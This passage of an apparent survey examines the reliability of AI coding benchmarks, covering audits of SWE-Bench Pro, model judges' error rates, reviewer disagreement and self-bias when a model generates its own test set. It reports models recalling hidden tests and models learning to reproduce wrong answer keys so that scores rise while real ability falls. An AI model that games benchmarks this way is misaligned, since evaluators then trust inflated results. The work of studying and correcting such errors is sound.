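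One way to measure the effect of memorization is to change the tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites MaxxBench, which altered the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated their tests to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones. Some of the 15.8-point drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. A model whose training data ended before DeepSWE appeared would be a good comparison, because its drop could not come from memorizing the tasks.

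The same work gives an example of a model recalling a hidden test. In a musical harmony task, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the tests check, although the instructions contain none of them. This is weaker evidence than the Gemini example, because the model might have used the standard ranges printed in harmony textbooks.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI published GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk because of possible memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote to its published score for Claude Opus 4.7.

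### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Pro adds a list of requirements and a description of any new functions to each problem statement, so its tests should have been less likely to check for unspecified behavior. Five months later, OpenAI audited Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

The July audit covered the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Then OpenAI reviewed those 286 in two ways:

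- Agents with access to each task's code ran tests, read files and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This path called 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. This path called 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. It also reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 249 out of 286. The engineers also rated severity, so perhaps they considered the faults in the other 37 tasks minor, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

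The engineers and the agents agreed less on what was wrong. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgement matched the type of fault the agents identified. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the agents named as the fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30) and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69). This is probably because the agents spent much of their time on failed attempts, which don't reveal weak tests.

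The engineers' labels were not fully independent of the automatic analysis. They formed a first opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the gold patch, but could read the analysis before choosing a label. They also knew, or could easily guess, that the filter had flagged every task they reviewed. OpenAI could have tested whether this affected the labels by recording the first opinions separately and mixing in some tasks that the filter had passed.

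Mixing in such tasks would also have shown how many faults the filter missed. Neither path covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so the audit does not show how many of them are broken. If a tenth were, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark. A random sample of 100 unflagged tasks would have given a rough estimate. Outsiders cannot easily work this out themselves because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. He argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail: what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests need, what the makers did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

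### What turned up among the unflagged tasks

Scale AI, the data company behind SWE-Bench Pro, later reviewed all 731 tasks with Reflection AI, another AI company. Their review gives some idea of what a filter misses. Dan and colleagues first ran an automated audit that flagged 387 tasks, or 53%. Engineers revised these until about 700 of the 731 passed. Two new audits then flagged 200 tasks in the revised set. In one, an agent compared each instruction with its tests and gold patch, and a person reviewed its flags. In the other, a model judge read the failed runs of four agent setups and decided whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The first audit flagged 161 tasks and the second flagged 54, but only 15 tasks were flagged by both.

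Twenty-three engineers then checked each flag and rejected those on 45 tasks. In 26 of those tasks, the audit had wrongly flagged the instruction as giving away the solution. The engineers corrected an instruction if it left out something the tests required. They discarded a task if its tests were faulty, because rewriting tests would change what the benchmark measures.

Each corrected instruction went to another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch and had to solve the task from the new text alone. The correction counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

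A final review covered the whole set, including the tasks that the last two audits had not flagged. It added missing requirements to 94 instructions and corrected contradictions in two more. At most 17 of these 96 tasks could have been among the 200 flagged ones, so at least 79 of the 531 unflagged tasks, or 15%, had an instruction that did not match its tests. That is a lot for a set that had already been repaired once. But many of the edits only stated a value or name that the tests already required, and an agent might well have guessed some of those.

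The team changed or removed 480 tasks, 66% of the benchmark, but this does not mean that two thirds of the tasks gave wrong verdicts. For 223 of the 480, the team changed only the files that run the grading, for example so that a task runs the relevant tests rather than the whole project's. Excluding grading and environment faults and 21 miscellaneous cases leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. That is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two teams sorted faults differently.

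Models' results support many of the repairs. One task asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the program cannot read an application's name, the tests require "Sample", but agents following the original instruction returned "Sample.app" or an error message. After the engineers added a sentence about removing the ending, all five systems they ran solved the task. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with corrected instructions, 18 of which every earlier setup had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15, though it is unclear whether that is 15 of the 27 or of the 18.

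### Model judges with a known error rate

Human reviewers are slow, and a model judge is useful only if somebody has measured its mistakes. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) measured these mistakes for one fault, tests that demand details the specification leaves open. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who had read the specification but not the tests, and to decide whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. Each model scored the task from 1 to 4, and a task counted as faulty only if both scores were at least 3.

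To measure accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu assembled tasks already known to be faulty or sound. The faulty ones were tasks that OpenAI's annotators had unanimously marked as likely to reject valid solutions, and Pro tasks that another team had repaired for the same reason. The sound ones were Verified tasks that the annotators had cleared and that at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved in different ways. Aggarwal and Hu developed their instructions on 138 of these tasks and tested them once on the other 206. In that test, the judges flagged 100 of the 112 faulty tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%).

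Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). One flagged Verified task is from Django, and its issue says that a date field must not crash when a user submits an enormous year. The tests require the exact result "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, prevents the crash but fails the tests.

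With known error rates, the share of flagged tasks can be corrected:

true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate).

For Verified, this gives (0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043), or about 22.5%, which is close to the raw 23.4% and above the 16.4% minimum from OpenAI's audit. The correction matters more for Pro, where the judges caught only 78% of the known faulty tasks. Their false-flag rate on Pro is unknown because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks they could be sure were sound. If the judges wrongly flag about 4% of sound tasks, as on Verified, the true share of faulty tasks is about 42%. If they wrongly flag 15%, it is about 32%. The tasks used to test the judges were clear cases, and the judges probably do worse on borderline ones.

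| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks | Who decided | Faulty tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first path | Agents, then a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, second path | Five engineers per flagged task | 249 | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Two model judges, overly strict tests only | 258 | 35.3% |
| Dan and colleagues | Engineers and a final review | 480 changed or removed | 65.7% |
| The same, without grading setup and miscellaneous cases | | 212 | 29.0% |

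Human screening does not seem to remove this fault. OpenAI's engineers had checked the Verified tasks for overly specific tests, and the judges still flagged nearly a quarter of them.

### Testing the flags by running code

A judge that only reads text could be flagging tasks because they are hard. The top 30 agents on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others, but either unfair tests or harder tasks could explain that gap. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks where the specification left a choice open. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and accept the gold patch and every patch that had passed the original tests.

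They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% passed the loosened tests. Looser tests will always pass more patches, so for comparison they also made the model relax one requirement in each of a set of tasks that neither judge had flagged. In that set, 29% of the regraded patches passed, mostly from five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected had missed a related case that the original test was right to check. So at least some of the 61% will also be wrong. One loosened pylint test, for example, accepts any absolute path that contains the word "pylint", including paths that make no sense.

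If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit. One of the two judges was the same model that loosened the tests, so its agreement with the flags is not fully independent.

False rejections therefore lower scores on Verified by up to 12 points, while the stronger tests in SWE-ABS suggest that false acceptances raise them by about as much or more. The two errors may partly cancel by chance in a model's overall score, but they affect different tasks.

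### What the errors do to rankings

Aggarwal and Hu calculate that 28 of the top 30 agents would change rank, by up to ten places, if the newly passing patches counted. With the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*, all 30 change rank, and the agent in first place falls to fifth. These changes are weak evidence about test errors in particular, because the agents' scores were so close to begin with.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined the official top 30 of September 2026. Neighbouring agents were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is one or two tasks. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and this share varied between agents by about two points, several times the gap between neighbours. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs. Removing the same share of passes at random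 also reversed about eight pairs, so almost any change of this size would reshuffle the list.

The correction reduced the number of agents statistically tied with the leader from 23 of 30 to five, which matters more than the order of agents with adjacent ranks. An audit can therefore show which agents belong in the leading group even when it does not show which of two adjacent agents is better.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

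In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study that measured how consistent expert reviewers are. It hired four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are projects used in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents and 47 written by people, and decided whether they would accept each one. The projects had accepted all 47 human patches years earlier, but METR did not tell the reviewers where any patch came from.

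The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. With only 47 patches, the confidence interval is wide, from about 54% to 80%, but even at 80% they would have rejected a fifth of the code that their own projects had merged. They also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and the human patches averaged 90%, so much of the disagreement was about the last few improvements a reviewer might ask for.

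The review conditions explain part of the result. The maintainers had no automatic style checks or tests to run, although METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. The issues were old, and a project's standards can change. Maintainers also judge whether code is tidy and fits the project, which is a stricter standard than doing what the issue asked. METR used the 68% as a baseline, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below their test scores.

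METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the tests had rejected. They found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues, or 3.7%. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures describe different groups. OpenAI audited tasks that o3 kept failing, while METR's patches came from ordinary failures by agents from 2024 and 2025, many of which were probably wrong. METR's sample is also small, and the confidence interval reaches 18%. The maintainers also turned down a third of merged patches, so they will have turned down some valid patches that the tests had rejected.

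METR's human patches suggest a way to check any audit. Auditors can mix in some problems they know are sound and some they know are broken, without telling the reviewers. Suppose the reviewers flag 5% of the sound ones and 80% of the broken ones. If they flag 12 of the 100 randomly sampled problems, the correction formula used for the model judges gives (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), so the best estimate is that about 9% of problems are broken, rather than 12%.

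## Testing whether a benchmark favours the model that made it

The audits described so far count a faulty problem once, whichever model attempts it. But when a model wrote the problem, the fault may lower some models' scores more than others'. If DeepSeek-V3 writes a problem with a wrong expected output, it may later return the same wrong output and pass, while an equally good model from another company fails. Self-bias means that a model scores higher on a benchmark it generated than its ability on comparable problems warrants.

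### How a model can raise its own score

| What the generating model does | How this can help it | When tests grade the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the subjects | It may choose tasks that it does well | The advantage remains |
| Writes the specifications | It may understand its own wording better | The advantage remains |
| Supplies the expected outputs | It may repeat its own mistakes and pass | The advantage remains |
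| Removes problems it finds faulty | It may discard sound problems that it misunderstands | The advantage remains |
| Grades the answers | It may prefer answers that look like its own | The advantage disappears |

Grading by a model returns by the back door if a model adapts the tests to each answer, as in FrontierCode.

Wording matters more for code than the table suggests. AutoCodeBench's annotators found tests that call a function the specification never names. A model with the generator's naming habits is more likely to guess the name, so a problem can favour that model even when its outputs are correct.

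Tests written by a model can also miss that model's typical bugs. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write ten solutions to each problem in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. From the solutions that ran but returned wrong outputs, they chose the one for each problem that failed the fewest benchmark tests, so the bugs were hard to find. The same model then wrote new tests, which caught 25% of the faulty programs when it worked from the specification alone but 14% when it wrote them after the faulty code. Asking it to reason step by step did not help. AutoCodeBench has a similar weakness, since DeepSeek-V3 writes the solution and the test inputs in one step, although the sandbox supplies the outputs.

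A model-generated benchmark may not always favour the model that made it. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that generated tests miss far more bugs in programs written by people than in programs written by models. Tests aimed at the mistakes models usually make could be hardest on the model that wrote them, so a benchmark builder has to measure whether the tests help or hurt that model.

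### What a wrong answer key is worth

Take two equally able models, each of which solves a share a of the problems with correct expected outputs. A share e of the problems have a wrong answer key, meaning that the expected outputs contradict the specification. On those, the generator reproduces the wrong answer with probability s and passes, and the other model does so with probability t. Their scores are

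generator: (1 − e)a + es

other model: (1 − e)a + et.

The first term is the same for both models, so the generator gains e(s − t). With e = 0.12, s = 0.8 and t = 0.2, the gain is 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. If both models solve half of the sound problems, the generator scores 53.6% and the other model 46.4%. McEval's top three models were within two points of one another, so a gain of this size could decide which model ranks first.

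The values of s and t are assumptions. The generator will repeat a mistake if it misunderstands the task the same way every time, but probably not if it made a careless slip. The median solution that returns the upper of two middle values might be such a slip. If so, the same model would average the two values on its next attempt and fail the test. The other model's t is above zero because all models share some misunderstandings, and it is higher if the other model learned from the generator's output.

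The 0.12 is close to the share of AutoCodeBench problems that annotators judged invalid (12.4%), but most of those problems had incomplete descriptions rather than wrong outputs. The formula also covers incomplete descriptions if s and t are the chances of guessing the missing detail. Weak tests add a similar term. If each model gets a share w of the problems wrong, and the tests miss the generator's mistakes with probability u and the other model's with probability v, the generator gains another w(u − v). With w = 0.4, u = 0.15 and v = 0.10, that is two percentage points.

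### Measuring self-bias with a human benchmark

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the total advantage a model has on a benchmark it generated. Seven models each generated one benchmark of maths questions and one of language-understanding questions, then answered their own and one another's. Raw scores can't be compared across benchmarks because some may be easier than others, so the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same questions. They defined self-bias as a model's ratio on its own benchmark minus its ratio on a human-written one.

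Suppose the reference models average 60% on both benchmarks. A model that scores 66% on the human-written one has a ratio of 1.10. If it scores 72% on the benchmark it generated, its ratio there is 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10. Averaged over the seven models, the measured self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. With reference models at 60%, the maths figure would equal about six percentage points.

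Some models appeared to do badly on the questions generated by every model, including their own. Yuan and colleagues traced this to the models having seen the human benchmark in training, which raised the ratio used as their baseline. Contamination of the control set therefore makes self-bias look smaller than it is.

They then separated three causes by letting the model do only one part of the work at a time.

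| Cause | What the model did | Self-bias, maths | Self-bias, language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Reworded questions that people had written | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Subject | Wrote the questions, which o3-mini then reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers | Supplied the answer key for questions that people had written | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| All together | Generated the whole benchmark | 0.103 | 0.058 |

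The maths parts add up to 0.137, more than the total, so the causes overlap. Wrong answers are still clearly the largest cause, at two thirds of the sum in maths and four fifths in language. The subject figure is less certain because o3-mini, an OpenAI model, replaced human annotators and will have made some mistakes.

These results also allow a rough check on the assumed s − t of 0.6. When o3-mini checked the generated answer keys, it accepted 87.7% of them, so e was again about 0.12. If the reference models averaged 60%, a self-bias of 0.092 is about 5.5 points, which makes s − t about 0.45. This is only an indication, because the 87.7% comes from generated questions and the 0.092 from human ones, but 7.2 points seems plausible.

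### What mixing generators achieves

If several models each write an equal share of the problems, each has an advantage only on its own share. An outsider then trails an equally able generator by e(s − t) divided by the number of generators. The 7.2-point gap shrinks to 2.4 points with three generators and about 1.0 with seven.

Yuan and colleagues add several corrections to this. The generators pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and compare answers before settling on an answer key. In maths, these steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing the resulting benchmarks reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to benchmarks whose results agreed with the pool reduced it to 0.014. Averaged over all the settings they tried, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human benchmarks rose from 0.655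 to 0.833. The method uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

Self-bias also fell as more generators were added. With plain mixing, it was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Diluting a self-bias of 0.100 across the generators would give 0.033 and 0.014, so dilution explains most of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from how self-bias is measured, because the pool of reference models includes the seven generators. An advantage that all seven share raises the reference average and so partly cancels out of the result, but a model outside the group would still be at a disadvantage.

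None of the three tasks in the study was about code, and the third was commonsense reasoning. In maths, some wrong keys are miscalculations. A sandbox prevents these in code, so e should be lower there. The same model may be more likely to repeat the misunderstandings that remain, so s may be higher.

### Writing the test and grading it

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied machine translation, where a model can both write the test and grade the results, whereas maths answers are checked against a fixed key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in every language tested, including Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, and all three translated every text into English.

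Xu and colleagues tested the effect of generating the texts separately from the effect of grading. For the first, they had MetricX, a specialised translation metric, grade translations of the generated texts. For the second, the models graded translations of human-written texts. They measured bias as the rank a model gets from its own test minus the average rank it gets from the other two models' tests. The best rank is 1, so a negative number means that a model favours itself.

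| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models did both, each ranked itself first. Claude ranked itself more than half a place higher than the other two models ranked it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Their table supports this for Claude, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced at least as much bias as both roles together. Elsewhere they give slightly different averages for text writing (−0.12 instead of −0.17 for Gemini), so the rows may not cover exactly the same languages. It is safer to conclude that grading contributes more bias than writing. This is good news for code, because running tests removes the larger part. Two smaller reservations are that Google built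 both MetricX and Gemini, and that each model's "true" rank comes from only two competitors.

The bias from writing depends on how well the model knows the language. When the models translated English texts into Bemba or Aymara, no model's bias was greater than 0.15 in either direction. In the less common languages, at least ten four-word sequences were repeats in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Gemini and GPT-4.1 translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did. The bias was smaller on the 50 most varied of 200 texts than on the 50 least varied, at −0.17 compared with −0.24 for Gemini and −0.20 compared with −0.30 for GPT-4.1. A model that writes programming problems in a language it knows poorly might also reuse a few patterns, so problems in languages such as Racket may deserve a separate check.

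The three models also ranked three much weaker open models, and all produced the same order. A few points of self-bias don't change the ranking when the models' scores are far apart.

### AutoCodeBench's check on DeepSeek

Chou and colleagues built AutoCodeBench using only DeepSeek models, so that any bias would favour one family. They expected DeepSeek-V3's writing and DeepSeek-R1's filtering to help DeepSeek models. To offset this, they had a weak DeepSeek model remove the easy problems, which would presumably be those that DeepSeek models find easy. They scored five models at each stage to check the result.

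| Model | All problems | After removing easy ones | After removing faulty ones | Rise in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% | 26% |
| OpenAI o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% | 29% |

Only DeepSeek-V3 and o3 swapped ranks. DeepSeek-V3 started 0.7 points ahead of o3 and ended 3.3 points behind, so the difficulty filter worked against DeepSeek, as intended. Gemini's score could have fallen as far as it did only if the filter removed at least 29% of the problems. If it removed exactly 29%, DeepSeek-V3 had solved nearly all of the removed problems and o3 only about 91%. In that case, o3 failed some problems that a much weaker DeepSeek model solved ten times out of ten. Unstated conventions that DeepSeek models share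 could explain this, but so could a quirk of o3, because Gemini had solved all of the removed problems.

DeepSeek-R1 was the critic in the last step, so it might have kept the problems that it could solve itself. If a critic removed only problems that every model fails, every score would rise by the same percentage. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 26%, against an average of 23% for o3 and Gemini, a difference of 0.8 points. Qwen's score rose even more, so the extra rise may have nothing to do with model family. Chou and colleagues compared the rises in points, which favours strong models because the same percentage rise adds more points to a higher score.

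They conclude that their process may favour DeepSeek but that the impact is "minimal". The table supports this only for the filters. DeepSeek-V3 wrote every problem in all three columns, so any advantage from its subjects, wording or wrong answer keys would be present in the scores in all three. Detecting it would require problems from another source.

AutoCodeBench-Lite, which keeps only problems that models solved at least twice in total, could increase such an advantage. If two DeepSeek models repeat DeepSeek-V3's mistake, a faulty problem stays in the set. There is little sign that this happened often, since DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same as each other on both the full set (48.1% and 48.0%) and the Lite version (56.8% and 56.9%).

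### Direct tests on code benchmarks

Two code benchmarks have looked for favouritism by using problems written by more than one model. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,800 code-completion problems, in which a model fills a gap in a program. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidates from the same prompts, and about 600 from each remained after automatic checks and blinded human review.

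Kumarappan and colleagues scored nine newer models, six of which came from the same companies as the generators. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether an answer would pass, based on the tested model, the generator, the language, the type of problem, the length of the missing code, and whether the tested model and the generator came from the same company. The effect of a shared company was small and not statistically significant. They also ranked the nine models separately on each generator's problems, and the rankings were similar, with a correlation of at least 0.91.

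This is the best evidence that self-bias can be small in code, but each generator was older than the models tested on its problems. The study therefore measures whether a company's newer models benefit, not whether a model benefits from its own problems. GPT-5.5, for example, may no longer make GPT-4o's mistakes. The test could also miss a modest effect. For one model with a pass rate of 40%, the difference between its pass rates on 600 problems from its own family and 1,200 others has a margin of error of almost five percentage points. Combining six models narrows that margin by an amount that depends on how similar their answers are. The rank correlation is also not very sensitive, since it would still be 0.93 if four pairs of adjacent models in a ranking of nine swapped places.

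*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to alter 600 programming-contest problems, of which 492 remained after filtering. On the resulting benchmark, o4-mini came first with 70.3%, ahead of the newer GPT-5 with 67.7%. This lead is not clear evidence of self-bias, because o4-mini ran at its high reasoning setting and GPT-5 at medium. At medium, o4-mini scored 66.1%, behind GPT-5.

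UniCode reports that the ranking of models stayed consistent across different generators. Its scores also correlated above 0.9 with those on LiveCodeBench, which takes its problems from contest sites. But UniCode's scores range from 5.5% to 70.3%, so a few extra points for o4-mini would hardly change the correlation.

UniCode's oracle is more independent than AutoCodeBench's. A model first writes a slow program that tries every possibility, which is easier to get right than a fast one. Faster programs must match its outputs on small inputs, and the pipeline then uses the output that a strict majority of them produce on large inputs. If there is no majority, a model chooses between the two most common outputs, or the pipeline drops the input. All of these programs could still be wrong if the generator misunderstood the specification.

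Experts reviewed 113 of the generated problems and judged 98.2% of them valid. The team also checked the 115 problems that every model had failed and removed nine as invalid. This second check finds tests that reject every model's solution, but it misses a wrong answer key that only o4-mini matches, because that problem would count as solved.

Outside coding, *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that require software tools, compares each model's score on tasks from its own family with its score on the rest. The average difference is only 0.5 points, but some models show large differences in each direction. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Excluding its family's tasks moves it from second place to level with the third-placed model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower on its own family's tasks than on the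 rest.

Differences like these need not be self-bias, because GLM's tasks may have been easier for every model and Claude's harder. *MultivationBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about people's motives, compares the lead that models from the generators' families had on model-generated tasks with their lead on the other tasks. These models were stronger overall, but their lead was no larger on the model-generated tasks, so there was no sign of self-bias.

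### Model judges

When a model grades the answers, its bias can affect the scores directly and may extend to related models. In *CSWBench* (2026), a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was both a writer and a judge. Compared with human scores, it overrated its own texts by 0.45 more than texts from other model families, and texts by two other GPT models by 0.52 more. The gap between these two figures is within the margin of error. Excluding only the judge's own answers would therefore leave much of the bias in place. In this case, removing the GPT judge's scores for all GPT models did not change the ranking.

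Not every model used as a judge favours its own answers or those of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, marked its own answers down, and that Llama and Mistral judges did not favour answers from their own model families. It also warns that even a small bias can change rankings when all the models score highly.

For code, tests can check the judge's verdicts. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses a bias coefficient, the average of the judge's verdict minus the test result, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If 60 of 100 programs pass the tests and the judge accepts all 100, the coefficient is 0.40. A judge that accepts 20 wrong programs and rejects 20 right ones gets a coefficient of zero, so zero does not mean the verdicts are correct. Comparing a judge's coefficient on its own code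 with its coefficient on other models' code shows whether it favours its own.

Model judges make many mistakes even when they don't favour any model. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that model judges correctly classified 79.7% of correct programs and 63.5% of incorrect ones, an average of 71.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the judges wrote test cases first, they caught more of the incorrect programs (69.7%) but accepted only 63.8% of the correct ones, and the average fell to 66.75%.

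An outside judge does not solve this problem. DevBench used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is unrelated to any of the nine tested models, to rate how relevant and helpful each answer was. Its ratings agreed fairly well with people's (correlation 0.81). Gemini gave Mistral Medium 3.5 the highest score, 9.22 out of 10, although it passed only 32.1% of the problems. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 43.5%, but scored 6.11. Kumarappan and colleagues point out that the judge was not asked about correctness. Scores like these can supplement pass rates but can't replace them.

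### When one pipeline makes the training data too

Chou and colleagues note that their pipeline can also produce training data. The benchmark could favour any model trained on that data, whoever built the model, because the training problems would share the test problems' sources, formats and unstated conventions, even if no problem appeared in both sets.

Wrong answer keys do the most harm. If training rewards a model for passing generated tests, and some of those tests contain DeepSeek-V3's misunderstandings, the model learns to reproduce them. Its s in the formula rises towards the generator's, and its benchmark score improves while it gets worse at the actual task.

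Tencent, which made AutoCodeBench, tested its own small code model on it. Hunyuan-Coder-7B-Preview scored 33.4%, compared with 32.3% for ByteDance's Seed-Coder-8B and 22.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Readers can't treat this as a fair comparison without knowing whether Tencent trained its model on problems from the same pipeline.

The best protection is to assign whole projects to either training or testing before generating anything. A different model should write each set. Searching for near-copies, as DevBench did, also helps, though it cannot find shared conventions. DevBench removed a candidate if it and another program shared more than half of their combined four-token sequences, or if their structures were more than 85% similar after ignoring names and formatting. Comparing the 2,052 candidates with public benchmarks in this way eliminated 41.

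A training experiment can test whether a benchmark favours the model that made it. The builder trains two copies of a model, one on problems from the pipeline that generated the benchmark and one on an equal number from another source, then scores both on the generated benchmark and on problems written by people. If the first copy scores higher only on the generated benchmark, it has learned patterns specific to the pipeline.

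### Tests a builder can run

The first step is to use at least two generators from different companies, with the same prompts and the same number of problems from each. Every model then attempts every problem. In this invented example, models A and B wrote the problems and C is an outsider:

| Tested model | Problems by A | Problems by B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| B | 52% | 50% | +2 |
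| C | 46% | 40% | +6 |

Model A scores ten points higher on its own problems than on B's, while B appears to do two points worse on its own. C, which wrote neither set, scores six points higher on A's problems, which suggests that they are easier by that amount. After correcting for this difference, each generator has a four-point advantage on its own problems. Comparing each model's score on its own problems with its score on the rest, as in DynamicMCPBench, would have suggested a large bias for A and none for B. It is better to use several outside models, because a single one may happen to be suited to one set.

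For each generator, the builder should also publish a ranking that excludes that generator's problems and scores all models on the rest. If each model skips only its own problems, the scores come from sets of different difficulty. When two generators have close scores, the fairest comparison uses only the problems neither wrote.

The builder can test the largest cause in Yuan and colleagues' study directly with an independent oracle. A person or a model from another family writes a second solution from the specification without seeing the first. The builder runs both solutions on every test input and has someone check each disagreement against the specification, which gives e. Running the generator and other models against the wrong keys gives s and t, and rescoring every model with the corrected keys shows how much the mistakes changed the scores. A sample of 100 problems with e = 0.12 would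 contain only about 12 wrong keys, leaving a margin of error of more than 20 points on s, so it is better to run the second solution on the whole set. Two model families are less independent if they learned from each other's output, which Chou and colleagues mention as a reason such bias is becoming harder to measure.

If only the generator's family solves a problem, either the problem suits that family or the answer key contains an error that the family's models also make. The builder can count the problems that each family alone solves and have a person read those on the generator's list. Audits of only the problems that no model solved will miss these. To test the filter, the builder can have a critic from another family review the same candidates and check whether the generator's lead depends on which critic chose the final set.

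A control set written by people tests for the remaining causes, including subject and style. Its problems should match the generated ones in language, length and type, and they must be new, since contamination spoiled part of the comparison in Silencer. They should also be written without model drafts, unlike McEval's problems, which began as drafts by GPT-4 Turbo. The test is whether the generator's lead over an equally strong model is larger on the generated set than on the control set.

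Answering it takes many problems. The calculation involves four pass rates, two models on two sets, so the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(4p(1 − p) / n)

for n problems in each set, if all the results are independent. With p = 0.5, detecting a gain of 7.2 points takes about 740 problems in each set. Models tend to solve the same problems, which reduces the number. If the correlation between two models' results is 0.5, about 370 are enough. A control set of 50 problems could only reveal a gain of around 20 points or more, even with that correlation.

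## Working out the cost and dividing the work

At McEval's $6 a question, a control set of 370 problems would cost about $2,200. But that price was for correcting a model's drafts, and a control set must be written without them, so it would cost more. Published prices are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the work, done at different wages.

### EvoCodeBench: GPT-4 and developers do the same job

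In 2024, Li and colleagues paid to have the same work done by both people and a model, which few projects have done. Five developers with at least three years of Python experience wrote descriptions for EvoCodeBench's 275 problems and chose a subject label for each, such as "database" or "multimedia". GPT-4 Turbo did the same from the code. Five other developers then compared the results.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Developers |
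|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 hour 9 minutes | 23 hours |
| Cost at 2024 prices | $3.11 | $172.50 |
| Per problem | 15 seconds, 1 cent | 5 minutes, 63 cents |
| Description preferred (236 ties) | 30 | 9 |
| Subject label preferred (268 ties) | 3 | 4 |

The reviewers saw the code and two descriptions in random order, without being told which source each came from, though some may have recognised GPT-4's style. If neither source were better, a split as uneven as 30 to 9 would occur about one time in a thousand.

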